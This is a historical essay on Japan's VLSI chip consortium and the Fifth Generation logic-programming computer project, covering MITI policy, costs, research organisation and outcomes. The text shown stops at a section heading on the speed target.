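# Japan's VLSI Consortium and Fifth Generation Project, and What They Suggest about Pooled AI Efforts

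## Japan's computer industry and the ministry behind it before 1976

The VLSI consortium (1976 to 1980) and the Fifth Generation project (begun in 1982) were research programmes in which rival Japanese electronics firms worked together under Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). In the consortium, five firms developed methods for making denser memory chips. In the Fifth Generation project, researchers tried to build computers for artificial intelligence that would reason by logical inference. Many people in the United States and Europe saw the two programmes as a Japanese bid to dominate computing. Japanese firms won the world market for memory chips for some years, but they never dominated computing, and there turned out to be no market for the Fifth Generation machines.

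When a government pools AI work by bringing the researchers, money or computing power of separate organisations into one jointly run effort, other governments have to guess what that government is trying to achieve. Japan's computer projects let us compare such guesses with what happened afterwards. The comparison has to start in the early 1970s, when Japan was a long way behind a single American company, IBM, in computing.

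### Chips and mainframes

Computers work by switching small electric currents on and off, and from the late 1950s the switch was usually a transistor. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon containing many transistors and the wiring between them, so a factory can make the whole circuit at once instead of assembling it from parts. By about 1970 engineers had reached large-scale integration (LSI), with thousands of transistors on a chip. The next step was very large-scale integration (VLSI), with hundreds of thousands of transistors and eventually more than a million.

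The most important product in this history is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the chip that holds what a computer is working on. It stores each bit (a one or a zero) as an electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the circuit has to keep rewriting it, which is why the memory is called "dynamic". A 16K chip holds about 16,000 bits and a 1M chip about a million. To fit more bits on a chip, the maker has to draw finer lines. In the mid-1970s, the lines on a 16K chip were 3 to 5 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), and engineers expected a 1M chip to need lines less than one micron wide.

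Most of the money was in mainframes, the large general-purpose computers that banks, ministries and universities used for data processing. IBM set the pattern in 1964 with System/360, a family of machines in several sizes. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Brief History* explains that the same software ran on all of them because they shared one design. IBM also popularised counting computers in generations by their components: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, with VLSI to come as the fourth. The Fifth Generation project took its number from this count.

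Tanimitsu (谷光), in *超LSI国家プロジェクト* ("The VLSI National Project"), shows how much larger IBM was than Japan's computer makers. In 1974 IBM had sales of about 4 trillion yen and spent 300 billion yen on research, more than the total sales of Fujitsu, the leading Japanese maker, at 240 billion yen. IBM held 62.3% of the world computer market, while the six Japanese makers together held a little over 3%. In Japan, IBM's share was only about 30%, largely because of MITI.

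### MITI and its levers

MITI ran Japan's industrial policy from 1949 until 2001, when the government reorganised it as the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Okazaki's *Industrial Policy in Japan* defines industrial policy as intervention at the level of particular firms, industries and markets. MITI's officials had wanted a domestic computer industry since the 1950s. Shigeru Sahashi, who headed the ministry's heavy-industries bureau around 1960, later wrote that he feared Japan would permanently remain a second- or third-rate country without a computer industry.

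A 1957 law on electronics gave the ministry some funding, though very little at first, and let it exempt parts of the industry from the Antimonopoly Law. *Industrial Policy* (1982), a review by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found that manufacturers qualified for less than $1 million in research subsidies between 1957 and 1961. In those years MITI's power came mainly from its controls on imports and foreign companies. Computer imports faced quotas and a tariff, which until 1972 was 15% on main units and 25% on peripheral equipment. A 1950 law also required foreign companies to get permission to invest in Japan, license technology there, or send their earnings home.

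IBM ran into the last of these. It wanted its wholly owned Japanese subsidiary to be able to remit royalties, and MITI wanted IBM's basic patents for Japanese firms. Sahashi recalled telling an IBM manager that he would block the company by any means available unless it accepted Japan's conditions. The two sides settled late in 1960. Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and others got five-year licences at a royalty of 5% on machines and 1% on components, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Japanese computer manufacturers reach basic patent agreement with IBM* (2020). According to Shimamoto's *Unintended consequences of industrial policy* (2021), IBM also put off making its popular 1401 computer in Japan until 1963, which gave local firms time to develop competing models. But IBM kept full ownership of its subsidiary, and the patent licences did not include the practical know-how to build the machines.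 Most of the Japanese firms later bought that know-how from IBM's American competitors.

MITI also helped computer makers with finance. IBM rented out its computers, which takes a lot of capital, and Japanese makers could not afford to do the same. In 1961 MITI and the manufacturers set up a leasing company, the Japan Electronic Computer Company. It used cheap loans from a state bank to buy machines from its members and rent them to users. GAO reported in 1979 that those loans came to more than $643 million between fiscal years 1974 and 1977. A maker still had to buy its machines back when customers returned them, so a firm with poor products went on losing money. For research, MITI used loans that a firm had to repay only if the work led to a profitable product.

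MITI also used persuasion, which Japanese officials called administrative guidance. This had no legal force, and it worked partly because the ministry could grant or withhold favours. It often failed, and MITI so seldom got its first choice that it is hard to see the ministry as giving orders to industry. In 1960 it proposed merging the country's computer makers into a single state-sponsored company, in part because the Ministry of Finance disliked paying several firms to do the same thing. The manufacturers refused. According to Shimamoto, MITI then settled for a division of labour in which the firms shared research and leasing but each was free to make what it liked. He thinks this worked better than a merger would have, because the firms kept competing.

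By the mid-1970s MITI was losing its control over imports and foreign investment. Japan had joined the OECD, the club of rich economies, in 1964, which obliged it to open up to foreign capital, and American pressure grew as Japan's economy did. In April 1971 the government decided to open the computer market. It freed imports of integrated circuits in 1974, dropped the quotas on computers in December 1975 and had removed the remaining restrictions by April 1976, though tariffs stayed. *Japanese Industrial Policy*, a GAO summary from 1982, describes such controls as an important source of the government's power to direct industry, which it lost when they ended. MITI responded by writing to public bodies, utilities and banks as the quotas ended, urging them to choose domestic computers, and by putting far more money into research.

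### Rivals in one research association

That money usually went through a research association, a temporary legal body in which competing firms carry out a project together, usually with a state subsidy. The idea came from Britain (Ray 1993, *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*), though Western commentators later treated it as peculiarly Japanese. Masao Sugimoto, the head of a MITI laboratory, had admired the British research associations in the late 1950s, mainly because they helped small firms. A 1961 Japanese law made such associations legal persons and gave them substantial tax benefits, and twelve existed by 1965.

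The first one for computers started in 1962, when Fujitsu, Oki Electric and NEC set out to match an IBM machine of the day. Fujitsu took the main processor, and the other two took the secondary processors and the input and output equipment. Each company did its research on its own premises, and the three hardly talked to one another. They had trouble fitting the parts together, and by the time they delivered the computer in November 1964, IBM had announced System/360.

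In 1966, MITI responded to System/360 with a five-year project to build a machine that would outperform it. The state paid the whole cost, about 10 billion yen. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Launch of the large ultra-high-performance computer development project* (2023), 1.5 billion yen went to MITI's own Electrotechnical Laboratory and 8.5 billion to contractors. Hitachi built most of the main hardware and NEC the integrated circuits, while a software company jointly owned by Hitachi, NEC and Fujitsu worked on the operating system. MITI hoped that the three firms would settle on a common design. But it was not going to buy the finished computers, so it had little to offer in return, and each firm continued with its own design.

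Accounts differ on when the project legally became a research association. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, in *Establishment of the Ultra-High-Performance Electronic Computer Research Association*, gives 1966. Okuyama (奥山), in *半導体の歴史* (2011) ("History of Semiconductors"), dates the project to 1966 and the association to 1968. Ray says MITI formed no new associations between 1965 and 1970, because officials thought full state funding ruled them out. It seems likely that the "1966 association" began as a set of government contracts and became a legal association later, if at all in that decade.

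Sources also disagree about how much the project achieved. The Semiconductor History Museum is confident that associations of this kind made Japanese chipmakers more competitive, and it credits this one with getting Japan to make its own logic chips, nearly all of which had come from America. Ray is less positive, writing that the project met most of its targets but left a wide gap with IBM, and that none of its 39 patents involved more than one company. He acknowledges, though, that NEC's later strength in memory chips owed much to its specialising in them during the project. If he is right, the firms gained mainly by learning separately at public expense, and rather little by sharing.

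After IBM introduced System/370 in 1970, MITI pressed the six makers into three pairs (Fujitsu with Hitachi, NEC with Toshiba, Mitsubishi Electric with Oki) and subsidised new machines from each pair. By Tanimitsu's figures, the state had paid out about 57 billion yen by 1975, and GAO puts the total to 1976 at 68.6 billion. The state had spent 338 million yen on the first project, in 1962. Fujitsu and Hitachi announced their first models in November 1974, and by the time the market opened they had mainframes that could compete with IBM's current ones. But news of IBM's next plans had arrived while they were still developing these machines.

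### The alarm over Future System

According to Shimura in *IBM's Future System and NTT's Response* (2016), talk of an IBM project called Future System reached Japan around the autumn of 1973. The details came out because Telex, an American maker of computer equipment, had sued IBM under the antitrust laws in 1972, and IBM had to describe its product plans in court. Toshio Ikeda, the executive who had built up Fujitsu's computer business, obtained the plans through his American contacts and passed them to engineers at Nippon Telegraph and Telephone (NTT), then the state telephone monopoly. In the spring of 1974 an anonymous document of forty or fifty pages arrived by post at MITI, NTT and the computer firms. Only a small circle knew who had sent it. Tanimitsu, who worked at Mitsubishi Electric, learned from a book many years later that Ikeda and two NTT research managers were behind it.

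The forecast about memory frightened Japanese officials and engineers. IBM meant to have a 1M chip by 1980 and to put it in its next computers. Japanese firms had just finished developing 4K chips and were starting on 16K, where they trailed the Americans. Okuyama calculates that the four generations still ahead (16K, 64K, 256K and 1M) would take twelve years at about three years each, while IBM proposed to finish in six. These figures explain the alarm, which Okuyama colourfully compares to the effect of the Mongol invasions and the arrival of Commodore Perry's warships.

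NTT acted first, beginning talks with Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC that spring. In February 1975 it signed a development agreement with them worth 20 billion yen over three years. MITI began drafting its own plan the following month, partly in response to IBM, but also because the ruling party and the Ministry of Finance wanted less duplication in research spending and because NTT belonged to a rival ministry. The two schemes soon merged into what became the VLSI consortium.

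IBM had already cancelled Future System in February 1975, after its executives concluded that the design was too ambitious even for them. Yet in September Japanese newspapers were still reporting a timetable for a computer to counter it, and MITI was preparing to compete with a product that IBM had dropped. The mistake probably didn't do much harm, since denser memory would be useful whatever IBM did, but it shows how little Tokyo knew about its main competitor.

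So the consortium began as a defence by followers who feared losing their home market when its protection ended. But GAO observed in 1979 that Japan was now trying to compete with IBM in future technology instead of catching up with what IBM already sold. A follower that matches the leader's next product has reached the frontier, and its defensive motives for getting there may not predict what it does next.

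### Three claims that later readers ran together

Western discussion of these projects tends to move between claims of very different strength. As a mild example, the Computer History Museum's *Consortia pursue storage R&D projects* goes within a few sentences from Japan's leadership in 64K DRAM to a threat to key American companies and to "national interests".

The most modest of the claims is that Japan would lead in one product, DRAM. Market shares and the dates when firms released each generation of chip are enough to test it.

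In March 1978 Charles Sporck, president of the American chipmaker National Semiconductor, made the much larger claim that Japan would dominate the chip industry, warning that his industry would surrender to Japan within ten or twelve years if nobody intervened. To dominate computing as a whole, Japanese firms would have needed to lead in processors, software and sales networks as well as memory. They were far from leading in all of these when the consortium was at work. Computer exports were 8% of Japanese production in 1978, and IBM's Japanese subsidiary accounted for 43% of those exports. GAO reported a general view that the United States had a considerable lead in software.

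A state has a decisive advantage when its lead is so large that rivals can neither catch up nor stop it from getting its way. Even a very high market share cannot establish this, because firms sell their chips to foreigners, who can learn to make them. One would have to show that the lead turned into military or political power and lasted long enough for Japan to use it. The officials and engineers whose discussions Tanimitsu reconstructs had the narrower goal of having a rival to an IBM mainframe ready by about 1982.

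## How the VLSI consortium pooled rival firms' chip research, 1976 to 1980

By the summer of 1975 MITI planned for Japan's computer makers to develop the new chips together and then compete over the computers that used them. The companies wanted more money and less cooperation. According to Okuyama, they put the cost of matching IBM's next computer at 300 billion yen and asked the state for half of it. They wanted any joint laboratory to stick to basic research and the project to aim for a 64K chip, which they would need soon anyway. MITI wanted a large joint laboratory and a 1M chip. The project adopted the 1M target, but the joint laboratory ended up with about a ninth of the staff, which looks closer to what the firms had asked for, though Okuyama thinks the ministry more or less got its way.

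It isn't clear whose idea the joint laboratory was. Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, credits politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, who thought Japan had too many computer makers to cope with IBM, and describes MITI as sceptical. The National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations* traces the idea to MITI officials and the leaders of the ministry's Electrotechnical Laboratory. Okuyama thinks a MITI official borrowed it from NTT. None of these sources credits the companies, which Sakakibara says went along with the idea because they wanted the subsidy.

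### Five firms and three laboratories

The five firms were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. MITI wanted chips for large computers, so it left out consumer-electronics companies such as Sony and Sharp. It also dropped Oki, which was in financial trouble and relied on an American partner for its large machines. The first plan also left out Mitsubishi, and Tanimitsu reports that the company's president went to the ministry day after day to ask for a place.

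MITI sorted the five into two groups, each with a jointly owned research company. Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi owned Computer Development Laboratories (CDL), and NEC and Toshiba owned NEC-Toshiba Information Systems (NTIS). Both companies joined the association in their own right, which is why some sources count seven members. They did the applied work of turning new methods into chips that a factory could make. Sakakibara found that each company's staff were scattered among its parent firms instead of working in a single laboratory, and that they exchanged little information.

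In the joint laboratory, by contrast, people from all five firms worked side by side. None of the roughly forty other research associations that MITI was then subsidising had a laboratory like it. The firms argued for about half a year before agreeing to put it on one floor of NEC's new research building in Kawasaki. According to Sigurdson's *VLSI Revisited* (2004), it had its own entrance and dining room so that NEC would not benefit from hosting its rivals' researchers. The Electrotechnical Laboratory lent a few researchers, including Yasuo Tarui, who directed the joint laboratory and had worked on semiconductors since 1951.

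Tanimitsu gives these staff numbers:

| Laboratory | Firms | Staff in the first year | Final staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | all five | 54 | 100 |
| CDL | Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric | 65 | 400 |
| NTIS | NEC, Toshiba | 186 | 370 |

The joint laboratory had about 11% of the final staff. In his memoir *超LSI共同研究所の思い出とその後の歩み* (2020) ("Memories of the VLSI Joint Laboratory and What Followed"), Tarui (垂井) puts its share of the association's budget at a little over a tenth. He first used that figure in 1977, when he was trying to persuade the firms that he could safely talk about the laboratory in public, so he had a reason to make it sound small. But the staff numbers support his figure. The two company groups kept nearly nine-tenths of the staff and the budget.

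The two founding dates given for the consortium, 1975 and 1976, are easy to reconcile. MITI announced the scheme in July 1975, and CDL was formed that December. The association held its inaugural meeting on 10 March 1976, which was still fiscal 1975 because Japan's fiscal year runs from April to March. Sakakibara's paper dates the project's start to fiscal 1975 in one place and fiscal 1976 in another. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* gives 1975, while another of the museum's pages gives 1976. Research began some months after the meeting. Tarui arrived in May, the laboratory moved into the NEC building in August, and its clean room was ready in December.

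NTT's programme with Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC ran alongside the consortium. Its first phase aimed at a 64K memory chip, and a second phase, from 1978, was to last another three years and cost another 20 billion yen. NTT set the specifications, and each company chose how to meet them. In the summer of 1975 MITI's minister asked NTT's president to avoid duplicating the ministry's project, and the president agreed to cooperate on chips for computers. But the two schemes merged only partly. NTT kept its own project under Hiroo Toyoda, who later shared a prize with Tarui for this work. Three of the five firms were therefore developing memory chips for two state sponsors at once, so it is hard to tell which programme any later chip came from.

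### What it cost and who paid

Sakakibara puts the cost at about 70 billion yen over four years, or $288 million at the exchange rate he uses. The state provided 30 billion of this and the companies the other 40 billion, which fits Tanimitsu's figure of 8 billion yen from each of the five. METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI, puts the total at 73 billion yen, with 29 billion from the state. Either way, the state paid about two-fifths. The National Academies' report puts the government's share at 60%, but it may have swapped the two shares, since the firms paid roughly that much. Sigurdson writes that the companies matched the state's 30 billion, which would make the total only 60 billion, but this looks like a rough description of the same arrangement.

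The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan gives a much higher figure, 110 billion yen, without explaining what it covers. I think the most likely explanation is that the museum included the two phases of NTT's programme, which came to 40 billion yen and would bring the consortium's 70 billion to exactly 110 billion, but no source confirms this. For the consortium alone, 70 to 73 billion yen is the right figure.

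The state's money was an interest-free loan on MITI's usual conditional terms. Most of it must also have gone to the company groups, CDL and NTIS. The joint laboratory cost perhaps 8 billion yen in all, so even if the state had paid for all of it, more than 20 billion yen of public money would have been left for the two groups.

The project's budget was large for the five Japanese firms but less so next to American spending. It spent about 17.5 billion yen a year, which Sakakibara estimates was two or three times what the firms could otherwise have spent on semiconductor research. The chairman of Texas Instruments, then one of the largest American chipmakers, said his company could and did spend that much alone. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, reportedly had 1,500 people and $117 million committed to VLSI.

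The money made it easier for engineers in Japan to buy expensive equipment. Colleagues at Mitsubishi Electric who had taken part told Tanimitsu that a machine costing over 10 million yen normally needed approval from head office. Under the project, section chiefs in their twenties could sign for equipment costing more than 100 million. Mitsubishi's directors had mostly built their careers in heavy electrical machinery and knew little about chips, and they found it easier to spend when MITI supported the purchase and their rivals were buying the same things.

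### Finer lines and better silicon

To make a chip by optical lithography, a factory coats a wafer (a thin disc of silicon) with a light-sensitive film and shines ultraviolet light through a mask that carries the circuit pattern. It then etches the pattern into the layer underneath and repeats the process for the next layer. Light blurs when the pattern is about as fine as its wavelength, so in the mid-1970s many engineers doubted that optical lithography could print the sub-micron lines of a 1M chip. An electron beam can draw much finer lines, but it has to draw the pattern piece by piece, whereas light prints a whole area at once.

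Three of the joint laboratory's six teams worked on this problem, and each built its own electron-beam machine. Tarui gave them two years for a first prototype, in which they could try out bold ideas, and the rest of the time for a second. Okuyama describes how the three designs grew out of what the team leaders' companies already knew:

- The Hitachi-led team used a very fine electron source from Hitachi's electron microscopes. Drawing a circuit took about a hundred times more current than a microscope needed, and at that current, charged gas particles battered the tip of the source out of shape. The team had to rebuild the machine around a much better vacuum, and finished last, in May 1979.
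- The Fujitsu-led team passed the beam through two square openings to cut it into a rectangle of any size. Circuit patterns consist mostly of rectangles, so the machine could expose one whole rectangle at a time instead of filling it in with a fine point. It could cover a 100-millimetre wafer in 9 to 15 minutes.
- The Toshiba-led team swept the beam back and forth while the table moved steadily underneath. Its leader, Yoshiyuki Takeishi, had seen a machine of this kind at Bell Laboratories in 1975, and Toshiba had built its own within ten months. The team's second version was ten times as fast as its first and drew lines half a micron wide.

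The laboratory had earlier work to build on. In *LSI and VLSI research in Japan*, Tarui (1979) dates the country's first computer-controlled machine of this general type to 1967. He had led that work at the Electrotechnical Laboratory, and the instrument maker JEOL built the machine.

Takeishi also argued for continuing work on printing with light, when many of his colleagues thought it had no future. The laboratory ordered steppers from the camera makers Nikon and Canon. A stepper shines light through a mask about ten times larger than the final pattern, shrinks the image with a lens, prints it on one small area of the wafer, and then moves to the next. Optical methods kept improving and proved better for mass production. Factories went on printing wafers with light, while electron beams were used mainly to make the masks. Sigurdson rightly counts this as a failure of the forecast behind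 the project, but the laboratory had invested in both methods.

The fourth team studied the silicon. As circuits shrink, a tiny flaw in the crystal can ruin a transistor, and a wafer warped by the heat of processing is no longer flat enough to keep the pattern in focus. The team bought wafers from five silicon producers, measured their warping and defects, and told each producer what it had found. It traced many of the defects to carbon and oxygen in the crystal. The other two teams worked on processing and testing, including etching with an electrically charged gas instead of liquid chemicals and scanning chips with a laser to find faults.

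### Why the firms could share this work

Choosing these subjects took nearly a year of argument. Tarui, who from October 1975 chaired the committee that chose them, recalls that the firms feared losing their know-how above all. They used much the same machines, but each had its own secret recipes for getting good chips out of them. So the firms' representatives proposed projects such as buying expensive imported equipment and meeting occasionally to evaluate it, which Tarui doubted was research at all.

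Tarui responded by restricting the joint laboratory to work that was "fundamental and common". Firms could do sufficiently fundamental work without bringing their existing recipes to it, and they could all use the results if the work was common. Lithography machines and silicon wafers met both conditions, partly because chipmakers generally bought them from outside suppliers. A better machine would help all five firms compete with IBM without giving any of them an edge over the others. The joint laboratory covered both subjects in full, but did only as much processing, testing and device work as they required.

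Tarui entirely left out chip design, which was closest to the product, and someone from one of the manufacturers later thanked him for that. The firms' detailed manufacturing methods stayed in the group laboratories. He described the joint laboratory as a shield for those methods, since people could discuss its work without revealing how any firm made a VLSI chip.

Company leaders seem to have been more willing to share know-how than the managers below them. At the founding party in May 1976, NEC's president, Koji Kobayashi, told Tarui that NEC would open up its know-how. Tarui was delighted, but he didn't repeat the remark for ten years because he thought it would embarrass Kobayashi and the department heads who were still guarding NEC's secrets.

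### Getting rivals to talk

Tarui chose many of the researchers himself. He began with about twenty people he already knew, then listed other promising engineers and asked the firms to lend them. Most were under forty. Firms commonly send their weaker people to joint projects, and according to the National Academies' report, some observers thought that this one, with its near-term goal of catching IBM, had trouble attracting the best. Toshiba, at least, sent Takeishi, the head of its integrated-circuit laboratory, for two years. The four-year limit probably made firms more willing to lend people, because they knew when they would get them back.

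All five companies wanted to lead a lithography team. Tarui chose Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba to lead the three teams because of their earlier electron-beam work, and gave Mitsubishi the processing team and NEC the testing team. Most members of each lithography team came from the leader's company, which also helped to build the team's machine. For example, Hitachi supplied eight people to the team it led. Tarui placed a few researchers from other firms in each team so that knowledge of all three machines would spread among the companies. The silicon team, whose leader came from the Electrotechnical Laboratory, had a much more even mix of members.

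So even in the joint laboratory, much of the work followed company lines. But staff from different firms did work together on some problems. For example, an NEC programmer and a Mitsubishi engineer worked as a pair on correcting for electron scattering, which blurs the gap between lines that an electron beam draws close together. Software has to correct the pattern before the beam draws it.

Sakakibara's study, based on interviews with participants and the association's records, is mostly about how researchers from rival firms came to trust each other. They were cold to one another at first. Meetings over topics, budgets and equipment were openly hostile, and the managing director, a retired MITI official called Masato Nebashi, said they looked like quarrels. The managers let the arguments continue. They also chose some problems that affected every team, such as warped wafers, so that the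 researchers had a reason to consult each other. About forty researchers met once or twice a month to present results, and every Saturday all the laboratory rooms were open to everyone.

Nebashi left the research to Tarui and, as he put it, spent four years drinking with the staff, listening to their complaints and trying to fix them. Some of the staff called it management by whisky. Tarui did not drink and seldom joined them, and he admits that he found it stressful to have his subordinates so often at parties with his boss. The home companies went on evaluating the researchers they had lent, because Nebashi thought people would cooperate more easily if they weren't worried about being forgotten at home. This also meant that the researchers' careers still depended on companies that competed with one another.

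The companies kept control of the project as a whole. Their vice-presidents and managing directors made the final decisions at a monthly meeting, and their department managers sat on the committee that chose research topics. A few days after work began, an executive from one of the firms told Tarui that the companies had treated him as a government official until then, but that things would now be different. Tarui was on civil-service pay, but the companies were now providing the money.

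As a result, Tarui couldn't say much in public. The committee let researchers publish academic results, but when an American engineering conference invited him to describe the laboratory in December 1977, the association refused. He reviewed already published Japanese work instead. Tarui says the committee never allowed outside visits while the laboratory was running, but Sakakibara lists visits to the association by IBM, Texas Instruments and others. Perhaps those visitors saw the offices but not the machines.

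### Patents, machines and suppliers

The association applied for more than a thousand patents. About half came from researchers in the joint laboratory, who made up only a ninth of the staff. These figures may overstate how productive they were compared with the group laboratories, because the firms kept their secret manufacturing methods in the group laboratories and did not patent them.

The patents also give a rough measure of cooperation. In Sakakibara's breakdown, 58% of applications named a single inventor and about 25% named several from the same company. Only 16% came from people at different companies working together. Tarui thought this a significant amount of interaction, and it was certainly more than in MITI's 1966 computer project, where by Ray's account no patent had inventors from more than one company. Still, 16% is a small share for a project meant to be joint. It shows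 that cooperation was limited, though it doesn't support Scott Callon's later charge that the cooperation was largely for show.

Patents don't record everything the firms learned. Tanimitsu's colleagues said the most useful thing was finding out how good the other companies were. One firm had often solved a problem that was holding up another, and an engineer might mention the solution in passing. Mitsubishi had the most to gain from this, because people in the industry ranked it near the bottom of the five, so its enthusiasm may not be typical. Some company insiders told Sigurdson they thought the project had failed. They said the firms' business divisions had shown little interest in it, and that only the equipment makers had really benefited.

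About fifty such outside companies, including Nikon, Canon, JEOL and the printing firm Toppan, took part without being members. According to Sigurdson, the association paid them for machines and services but kept them out of its discussions and did not share its research results with them, because it did not want outsiders to profit unfairly. They still seem to have done well. Chipmakers were normally vague about what they wanted, so as not to reveal their plans, and a supplier that worked closely with one chipmaker could end up with a machine that contained too many of that customer's secrets to sell to anyone else. The joint laboratory told suppliers plainly what all five firms needed, paid for the prototypes, and left the suppliers free to sell the finished machines around the world.

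When the project began, Japanese chipmakers depended heavily on American equipment. Sakakibara cites an estimate that a quarter to a third of the project's budget was spent on machines from the United States. Imports fell from 70 to 80% of the Japanese market for chipmaking equipment in the project's first years to about 50% in 1980. Nikon brought out a commercial stepper that year, and Canon followed in 1983. The consortium had ordered early versions of these machines, so its link to them is unusually direct, though it was surely not the only cause. It is much harder to tell whether the consortium also explains the later success of Japanese memory chips.

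American companies complained that the association was keeping its patents to itself, and in January 1980 MITI announced that they could license all of them. The joint laboratory closed that March, on schedule. The firms divided up its equipment without a dispute, and every researcher on loan went back to his company. Nebashi became an executive at IBM's Japanese subsidiary. CDL and NTIS, where most of the work had always been done, carried on until 1986.

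## What the Fifth Generation project tried to build and what it built

Engineers in the VLSI consortium knew from IBM's plans which chip they had to match. In 1979, while that work was still under way, MITI began planning a kind of computer that nobody had built. It commissioned a three-year study from the Japan Information Processing Development Center, which brought in researchers from companies, universities and government laboratories. Koichi Furukawa, later a deputy director of the research centre that ran the project, recalled that the study's committees met well over a hundred times. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces much of his account for American readers.

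The committees considered several kinds of computer, including scientific supercomputers and faster workstations. By the end of 1980 they had settled on a machine that would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from a large store of facts and rules. Furukawa says that Japanese computers had caught up with foreign ones by then, and that people were discussing whether national projects should take on riskier, more original research.

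MITI presented these ideas in October 1981 at a conference in Tokyo that alarmed many foreign observers. The speakers discussed far more than MITI went on to fund. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the project's research, explained the cuts in a 1992 speech printed in the *Scientific Information Bulletin* (Yamamoto and Barron 1992). The planners dropped machine translation because they thought nobody could finish a system that intelligent in ten years, and because some Japanese companies were already developing simpler ones. They also dropped most of the work on pattern recognition, which MITI had already funded for a decade.

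Fuchi complained that people were still judging the project by the dreams of 1981. The organisers were partly to blame. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel, who spoke at the 1981 conference, wrote in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) that the first report had included a grand vision for political reasons, and that the public mistook it for the project's targets.

### ICOT and its budget

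In 1982 MITI and the computer makers set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo. According to Cusumano's *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (1989), it started with 50 researchers and had 90 by 1989. The five firms from the VLSI consortium lent staff, as did Oki, Matsushita and Sharp. Almost 200 Japanese researchers worked there over the decade, most for three or four years before returning to their employers. In 1992 nearly all of the 100 or so researchers at ICOT were under 35.

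MITI planned for ten years of work, to March 1992, and then added an eleventh for evaluation and improvements. Furukawa gives these budgets:

| Stage | Fiscal years | Budget (billion yen) | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | 8 | a workstation for logic programs |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | 22 | a parallel language and a first parallel machine |
| Final | 1989–91 | 21 | larger parallel machines and trial applications |
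| Extra year | 1992 | 3.6 | evaluation and improvements |

These add up to roughly 54 billion yen. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993) gives 54.15 billion for the same years, and the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* also gives about 54 billion. Other accounts include a two-year follow-on, in which ICOT adapted its software to ordinary computers. That is presumably why *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya 1996) dates the project's completion to March 1995. The follow-on also explains why another total, which runs to 1994, is just under 57 billion yen. The difference suggests that the follow-on cost 2 or 3 billion.

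The state paid for all of this research. MITI first proposed a budget about twice as large and expected the firms to contribute, but they declined. Cusumano found that only Mitsubishi Electric, which had agreed to build the hardware, was very enthusiastic. The work was risky and had no obvious commercial use. Most of it also took place in shared laboratories with common targets, so a firm could not easily use the money for research it wanted to do anyway. In the VLSI consortium, by contrast, the firms had paid about three-fifths of the cost and did most of the work in their own groups.

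The Fifth Generation project was small compared with the industry around it. Its most expensive year, 1991, cost 7.2 billion yen. Japanese makers of electronics and communications equipment spent about 2,150 billion yen on research in 1990, about 300 times as much. (The 1991 figure sometimes appears as 7.2 million yen, but that must be an error, since Furukawa puts the total for 1989 to 1991 at 21 billion.) IBM alone had spent about 370 billion yen on research in 1982. MITI spent about 5 billion yen a year on the Fifth Generation, less than the 7.5 billion a year it spent on the VLSI consortium.

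### Computing by proving

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that the computer carries out in order. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer answers questions by proving things from them. The best-known language for this is Prolog, which dates from 1972. Here is a small Prolog program about an airline:

```
flight(tokyo, sendai).
flight(tokyo, nagoya).
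flight(nagoya, osaka).
reach(X, Y) :- flight(X, Y).
reach(X, Y) :- flight(X, Z), reach(Z, Y).
```

The first three lines are facts about which flights exist. The last two are rules, in which `:-` means "if", the comma between conditions means "and", and a capital letter can stand for any city. Under these rules, you can reach Y from X if there is a flight from X to Y, or if there is a flight from X to some city Z and you can reach Y from Z.

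Now suppose a user enters `reach(tokyo, osaka)`, which asks whether it is possible to get from Tokyo to Osaka. Prolog works backwards from the question:

1. It tries the rule for direct flights and finds no flight from Tokyo to Osaka.
2. It tries the rule for connecting flights, which needs a flight from Tokyo to some city Z. The first one in the list goes to Sendai.
3. It looks for a way from Sendai to Osaka. No flights leave Sendai, so this fails.
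4. It returns to its choice of Z and tries the next flight, to Nagoya.
5. It finds a direct flight from Nagoya to Osaka and answers yes.

Returning to an earlier choice in this way is called backtracking. The programmer wrote no instructions for it because Prolog searches through the alternatives automatically. The same five lines work for other queries. For example, `reach(tokyo, Where)` finds every city a traveller can reach from Tokyo.

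Each time Prolog successfully matches a question to a fact or a rule, it makes one logical inference. The Tokyo to Osaka query takes eight inferences. Engineers measured the speed of such systems in logical inferences per second (LIPS). A machine running at 100,000 LIPS would answer this query in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

### Why ICOT chose logic

ICOT wanted to run AI programs on parallel computers, and its researchers thought logic programming could connect the two. Much of the excitement in AI around 1980 was about expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists to problems such as diagnosing a fault. Such rules are fairly easy to write as a logic program. In *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, Kowalski also saw uses for logic in databases and in specifying what software should do.

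On the hardware side, logic programs seemed easy to divide among processors. The airline program does not specify the order in which to check flights out of Tokyo, so one processor could explore Sendai while another explored Nagoya. If a rule has several conditions, different processors can sometimes check them at the same time. An ordinary program is much harder to split because any instruction may depend on the result of the one before. With logic, the computer might find the parallel work with little help from the programmer.

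Fuchi had worked on this idea with colleagues for about four years before 1980. In 1992 he admitted that he had pushed his own view of the project throughout. He considered the project a success and credited this mainly to its researchers' shared belief in parallel inference. He wanted to test one clear hypothesis on a large scale, but this made the whole project depend on logic programming, from processor design to applications.

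### The speed target

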